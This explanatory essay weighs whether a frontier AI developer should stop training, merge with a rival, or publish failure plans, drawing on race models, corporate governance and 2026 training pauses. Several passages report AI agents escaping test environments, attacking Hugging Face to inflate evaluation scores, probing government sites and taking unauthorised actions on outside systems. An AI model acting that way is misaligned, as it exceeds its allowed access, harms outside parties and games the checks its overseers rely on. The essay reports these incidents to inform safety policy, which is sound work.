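# Should a frontier AI developer stop training, merge with a rival, or publish its plans for alignment failure?

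## What are the three options, and who would have to choose?

Many people at the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence think it could escape human control. The companies keep building it, partly, they say, because rivals would build it anyway. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, warned investors in October 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a company that declines to build AI denies people its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is reckless.

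A frontier AI developer has at least three alternatives to carrying on as before. It could stop training new models, merge with a rival so that fewer companies race, or publish in advance what it will do if it fails to make its systems safe.

### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The term excludes companies that only use these models, such as a firm that rents OpenAI's models to run a help desk.

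Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next. For example, training adjusts the model until it treats "Paris" as a likely continuation of "the capital of France is". In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a broken program, and the training process rewards successful attempts. A company could stop one stage and continue the other.

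Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case of misalignment. During a cybersecurity evaluation meant to measure its models' skill, the models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to raise their scores (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the company's corporate restructuring. Alignment failure, in the broad sense, occurs when a developer's methods do not make a system safe enough to train further or use, whether or not anyone notices.

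Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including law, biology and military strategy. Current models have that kind of margin on some narrow tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made a small AI training program run about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster.

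Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says the field is not there yet. But AI already does much of the work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. A month earlier, the company had given AI agents an open question in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

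### Who is in the race

Three American companies lead frontier AI development in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes the Gemini models. Meta and xAI, which SpaceX owns, also compete. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, counts only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download.

The three leading developers are probably a few months apart at most. This is a rough judgement based on how easily the lead shifts, since a ranking of released models does not translate directly into months. Mowshowitz (2026) describes one such shift in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its own standards, while users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

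Better measurements exist for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these measurements also give a fair idea of how far behind China's developers are.

- Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
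- *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8–10 months on tests whose questions are private.

The last result is a reason to treat the smaller figures with some caution. Public questions may have appeared in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores of the models that rely on them most. Both estimates also compare released models, but a developer can use a model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

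Even a four-month lead is meaningful at the current pace. By Anthropic's reading of the public data, the length of task that AI can complete on its own has been doubling roughly every four months, so a developer four months behind would have a model that can complete tasks about half as long.

### The menu

A stop could range from a short pause to closing the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. In a fuller stop, a company would end all training that pushes the frontier, including pre-training and reinforcement learning, but keep selling its existing models. The most complete stop would be to close the company, or at least its AI business,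 and release its staff and computers for others to use. A developer could do any of these alone (a unilateral stop) or with others, under shared conditions that each could verify (a coordinated pause). Either way, the aim is to give alignment research more time, so that it might catch up.

Stopping differs from what a growing number of people in the industry call pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean moderating when AI above a given capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

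Merging would remove one competitor and some of the pressure to hurry. A full merger would put two developers under one board, with one budget and presumably one main training programme. Shared ownership is a weaker form, in which each company stays separate but gains something when the other does well. Some shared ownership already exists. Google, which competes directly with Anthropic, bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026, and Anthropic can ask Google for up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter account based largely on the company's prospectus. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success and help it instead. This stop-and-assist clause falls somewhere between a stop and a merger.

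The third option is to publish plans for alignment failure without changing the training itself. Its supporters hope that a company will find it harder to weaken a commitment that staff, rivals and governments have all seen. The shortest version is a single sentence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind or who at Anthropic would decide. A full contingency plan would specify both, along with what would then happen to the models, staff and customers.

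A developer could combine the options, for instance by publishing a plan whose last step is a stop or a merger.

### Who inside a company can decide

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints a chief executive to run the business. The chief executive would normally give the order to halt a training run, but the board could also order a halt and dismiss a chief executive who refused. The board has to agree to the terms of a merger, and shareholders usually vote on them.

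The law also shapes what directors may weigh. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum, because it was so far above the company's estimated worth. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to avoid that problem. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

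This form permits a costly stop but does not require one. If directors halted training, they could cite the company's purpose to answer a complaint about lost profits. They could also cite it to justify continuing, by arguing that the world is safer with their company at the front. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its share structure splits power among five classes of stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

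| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the co-founders | At most 49.9% of general shareholder votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including for directors the trust does not pick | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
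| N | Mainly business partners, among them Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Public investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to stop or restart training, and neither can Google through its non-voting stock. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, although its trustees might seem well placed to order a halt because they have no financial stake. If the trustees wanted a halt and the executives did not, the trustees' main recourse would be to replace directors, which could take longer than a training run. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

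In practice, Amodei and the board would decide. In early October, before the share sale, the board had seven seats, one of them vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Creditors and suppliers also matter, though they have no vote. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand for its products, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The company could therefore still owe money under these contracts if the board stopped training.

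A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity. On paper this rule is stronger than Anthropic's, because it bars the directors from weighing profit. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require precautions, up to halting a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback.

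Not For Private Gain doubts that the arrangement works as written. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the company's board, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company. The committee's power to halt a release may also let it halt a training run, but that depends on what counts as a "safety and security" decision, which OpenAI has not publicly explained.

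Google has no public benefit status. DeepMind belongs to a conventional public company, so its leaders would need the parent company's consent to stop training for long.

### The beliefs behind the disagreement

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about the options, and a small calculation helps to show why. Suppose a developer will build superintelligence first unless it stops. Let *C* be the chance of catastrophe if the developer builds it, *R* the chance if a rival does, and *P* the chance if everyone pauses long enough to do more safety work. If the developer stops, the others follow with probability *q*. The risk of catastrophe from stopping is then *qP* + (1 − *q*)*R*, which is lower than *C* when *q* is greater than (*R* − *C*) / (*R* − *P*).

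| What the developer believes | *C* | *R* | *P* | Stopping lowers risk if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are much less careful | 15% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| Rivals are just as careful | 15% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Alignment is so hard that care helps little | 60% | 62% | 40% | 9% |
| A pause now comes too early to teach much | 15% | 25% | 14% | 91% |

The sum leaves out the harms of delay, such as cures arriving later, and any harm from an authoritarian state taking the lead. Even without these, the answer ranges from stopping if there is any chance that others will stop too, to stopping only if the developer is nearly sure they will. A merger would affect *R* by putting the rival's project under joint control. A published plan might raise *q* if it helped others to trust the stop and copy it.

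Even people within one company disagree about how hard alignment is. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading developers are "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Amodei's own range starts at 10%, yet he believes that AI can be safe. These probabilities therefore matter less than how far a developer's own care can reduce them.

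The timing of a pause matters because safety researchers need relevant models to study. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Someone who expects progress to stall before AI reaches that point has much less reason to support a stop today.

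Of the three, the carefulness of rivals is the hardest to judge from outside. A developer has an obvious interest in thinking itself the responsible one, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all broken into other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Worry, at least, is widespread. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, in a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not call for a slowdown, and few of them have any say in what their employers train next.

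## How does a race push developers to take more risk?

The employees who signed the July letter also said that "intense competitive pressure", a phrase Axios quoted, would keep any company from slowing down by itself. This pressure is usually called race dynamics. Each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, than it would without competition, because a rival might get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

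The first formal model of the problem dates from 2013, and economists published several new ones in 2026. The models show which assumptions make racing dangerous, and so what a stop, a merger or a published plan would have to change. They can't be used to estimate the real chance of a catastrophe.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

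A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and enmity 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 (the chance that its AI works) and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point less likely to work, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same for the same reason. Each has reason to keep cutting until both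 reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of building a safe AI. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had a 50% chance of building a safe AI, with no risk of disaster.

With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, each picks a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. They give these chances of disaster:

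| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Disaster is much less likely when *µ* is high, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Lower enmity also reduces the danger in every case, since a team that finds its rival's success acceptable has less reason to take risks.

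More teams usually make a disaster more likely. A team with four rivals expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous, but a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals. The last two rows are an exception because each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a five-team race.

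Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities also adds to the danger. When all capabilities are public, the leader can work out how careful it can be without losing its lead. At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team picks a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and teams are more careful when they can't tell how close the race is.

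The model leaves a lot out. Teams choose once and cannot react to one another. Some team always builds the AI, so stopping is not an option. The model also doesn't let a team treat a disaster as worse than losing to a rival it fully opposes, although many people would consider human extinction much worse.

### What newer models change

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same, splitting them among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. When the market is large enough, firms race even though the AI they are racing to build has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a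 firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab spends 5% of its computing on safety and divides the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable.

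| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

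The three-lab row consists mostly of inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan tuned the model so that three racing labs would choose to spend 50%. The other rows each change something from that baseline, so the differences between rows are more informative than any single figure.

Two forces drive the labs in this model, and neither alone would make them race nearly as fast as both together. The first is the contest for customers and commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The second is that each of the three labs takes into account only a third of the danger that its own research adds. Without the contest, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest stays but each lab counts all of the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%.

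Racing also undoes part of the benefit of safety work. Gan tests a rule requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The labs respond by putting the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%.

The 2026 models largely match the 2013 model on how the number of competitors affects risk. Gan also tests a version in which each additional lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. In that version, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each lab from one to five.

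The finding about information holds up less well. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk disaster whenever the leader is ahead of it. They can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety knowledge. Their choice depends on three quantities: the rate *a* at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, the rate *b* at which its rival's progress lowers them, and the speed *g* of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

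- If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.
- In between, either can happen.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a rate of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead and its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the leader expects the rival to race forever, it races, because racing earns it 0.345 per unit of its initial profit rate and slowing down for a while earns 0.340. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, its best choice is to slow down too.

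When firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress helps them keep to a slower pace, because each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new models until release makes a slower pace harder to sustain, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because each team in their model moves only once. Real developers can respond to each other repeatedly, so the newer result is probably the better guide, at least while each advance is small enough for rivals to answer.

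### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, describe safety as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all of them took enough care, but each expects to gain by taking less. They argue that drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and wary customers make them bear the cost of failures. These forces are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A court also can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

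Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and companies can do that while competing on everything else. Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. Its payoff is *A* if both cooperate, *B* if it cooperates alone, *C* if it takes advantage of a rival that cooperates, and *D* if neither does. It should cooperate when

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *pC* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

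So there are five ways to make cooperation more likely. Companies could trust each other more, which would raise *p*, or one of the four payoffs could change. For example, a fine for careless development would lower *C* and *D*.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, so each prefers to cooperate if the other will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how fear of catastrophe turns the first game into the second. Suppose a developer counts winning as +1, losing as −1 and a catastrophe as −9, and that if both sides build superintelligence, each is equally likely to get there first. Its expected payoffs depend on how likely the winner's system is to cause a catastrophe:

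| What happens | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival pauses | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses, its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a developer does better by building, whatever its rival does. At 20%, it would rather pause as long as its rival pauses too. The preference changes at 10%, where building alone has an expected value of zero. Amodei's range for the chance that AI destroys humanity also starts at 10%.

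The switching point depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe seems compared with winning. It is 50% if a catastrophe seems as bad as winning is good, and falls to 1% if it seems 99 times as bad. One reader of the post objected that an individual leader might value winning very highly, because early superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

A stag hunt can still end in a race. With the payoffs in the 20% column, a developer should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing counted as −5 instead of −1, that threshold would rise to 71%. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the United States and China are already in such a position, which it calls the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

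Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a race in which one country starts ahead. The leader may find it in its interest to pause, because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind finds it in its interest to keep going, because it sees a chance to overtake.

### Does anyone gain by winning?

All of these models assume that finishing first brings a prize. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for AI Impacts, doubts that it does. Her essay for TIME compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice for all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that people are racing but says that going fast does not clearly serve even their selfish interests. She compares them to cities that are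 each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

Winning the race, even safely, may be worth less than developers expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Askell and colleagues note that in many markets companies that enter later do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

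This objection is stronger for humanity or countries than for companies. Grace partly concedes this in TIME, saying that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a lot. A company can also profit from being ahead for a year even if nobody wins outright. And if its leaders believe they are in a race, they may speed up whether or not they are right. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* gives this as a reason to have fewer competitors, since a company with few rivals is less likely to believe it is racing.

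### The race to the top

Competition could also raise standards. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them. In recruiting, for example, many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

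Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, since being at the front gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach and says the company has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running a race to better practices and a race to superintelligence at the same time, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters. He also says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and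 sometimes doesn't.

Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different decisions. A company can copy a rival's safety report without losing much time, and it may win over some recruits by doing so. If it slows down, the slowdown would have to attract a lot of recruits and customers to make up for falling behind.

### What competition has done so far

Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the game would last. Falling behind pushed people towards the unsafe option, but the data did not support their prediction that the level of risk would also matter. If company leaders behave the same way, convincing them that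 the danger is greater may not be enough to slow those who are behind. This result is evidence against models in which higher risk makes everyone more cautious, though players in a short game have far less at stake than a company does.

The effect of competition on real companies is harder to determine, because nobody can observe what they would have done without rivals. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, in February 2026 under competitive pressure. But the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon around that time over its refusal to let its technology be used in autonomous weapons, so the timing alone doesn't show that competition caused the change.

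OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote after the Hugging Face breach that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, only days before. It is convenient for a company to believe that its rivals leave it no choice, so this doesn't prove that the race is forcing OpenAI to take more risk. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits that would also have bound its competitors.

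A developer can hold back a risky model despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Neither Anthropic nor Google had promised to hold back a model in return. But cancelling a launch is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training, since the company can keep working on its next model while customers wait.

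## How much time would one developer's stop buy?

Cancelling a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, probably does little to delay more capable AI. How long any stop delays it depends on what work continues at the company and its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed parts of their training in 2026. One forecasting group estimates that Anthropic's latest delay, of at least six weeks, will postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days.

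### What a developer can stop

A developer could halt any of these activities and carry on with the rest:

- Release. Customers don't get the new model, but the company can still use it, including to build the next one.
- Use of new models for AI research. Researchers work with the previous model for a while, and training continues.
- Reinforcement learning. Models stop learning by trial and error, but pre-training and small experiments continue.
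- Pre-training. The company starts no new model from scratch, but it can keep improving the ones it has.

The developer could also halt all of its capability research. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes two versions of this. In one, the developer ends all frontier training runs. In the other, it also ends the small experiments researchers use to look for better methods.

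Some dangers remain if a developer stops only its releases. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could steal a poorly secured company's methods even if the company never releases a dangerous model, or never builds one.

A complete halt would be fairly easy to define. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company could use all of its computing power to serve customers, leaving none for frontier training. The company could still stockpile training data for later and find cheaper ways to run existing models.

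### The halts of 2026

Both companies halted some reinforcement learning that summer because their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during tests. Each announced a further halt or delay in the autumn.

| Developer | When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Security after the Hugging Face breach |
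| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Time to add live monitoring and strengthen test environments |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Training of its latest models | No end date given | Need for more safeguards after new incidents |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

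On 18 August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported OpenAI's first halt, which Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates to July. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the model automatically, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

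Anthropic disclosed its own halt about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. By then it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that neither company was stopping altogether.

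*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again in September, despite the company's fixes, and that it halted training of its latest models. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Two weeks had evidently been too short to solve even the problem of containing models during tests, which is much narrower than aligning them.

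Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had set a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and had moved the start of pre-training from November to January to meet it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

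At the same time, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but this is some evidence that investors would not immediately punish every delay.

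Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, may be better able to check.

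### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The estimate of two or three days comes from the AI Futures Project. It models a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. To test a policy, the group compares when AI reaches certain milestones with and without that policy. The assumptions are very uncertain, so the group reports the median of a wide range of possible delays. Lifland (2026) thinks the figure for Anthropic's delay is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

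A much simpler calculation shows how a delay can shrink this much. Suppose Anthropic's next model would make the company's research 6% faster, a figure chosen only for illustration. In 42 days without that model, the company would do 42 days' worth of research at its present speed instead of 44.5, leaving it about two and a half days behind. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the same delay would put the company 21 days behind.

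This assumes that the company makes up for the rest of the delay, which it can do in several ways. Its researchers keep finding better training methods, so the run that starts in January can use what they have learned since November. They can also continue reinforcement learning on existing models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it is plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into an AI that fully automates AI research.

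Delaying the next model also wouldn't take away the help that existing models give with AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI's help.

A company that improves its training methods without using them yet can advance faster later. Larsen and colleagues raise this concern about a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki for developers to agree on a limit for pre-training. If researchers kept improving their methods under the limit, a company that later broke it could catch up very quickly, and thieves could steal the methods and use them first. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay does harm only if the later speed-up outweighs the time gained. They would support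 it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better training methods.

The estimate depends on how much pre-training matters. If dangerous abilities come mainly from larger pre-trained models, Anthropic's delay would probably postpone them by more than a few days, and perhaps by most of the six weeks. The estimate also covers only when AI becomes dangerous, but Anthropic wants to use the time partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it makes them much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

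### Waiting periods

A waiting period, such as the 14 days Anthropic has promised, slows the feedback loop more directly because it delays the use of each new model in capability research. Amodei calls the promise an experiment. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency lengthen it.

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect on two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

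| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
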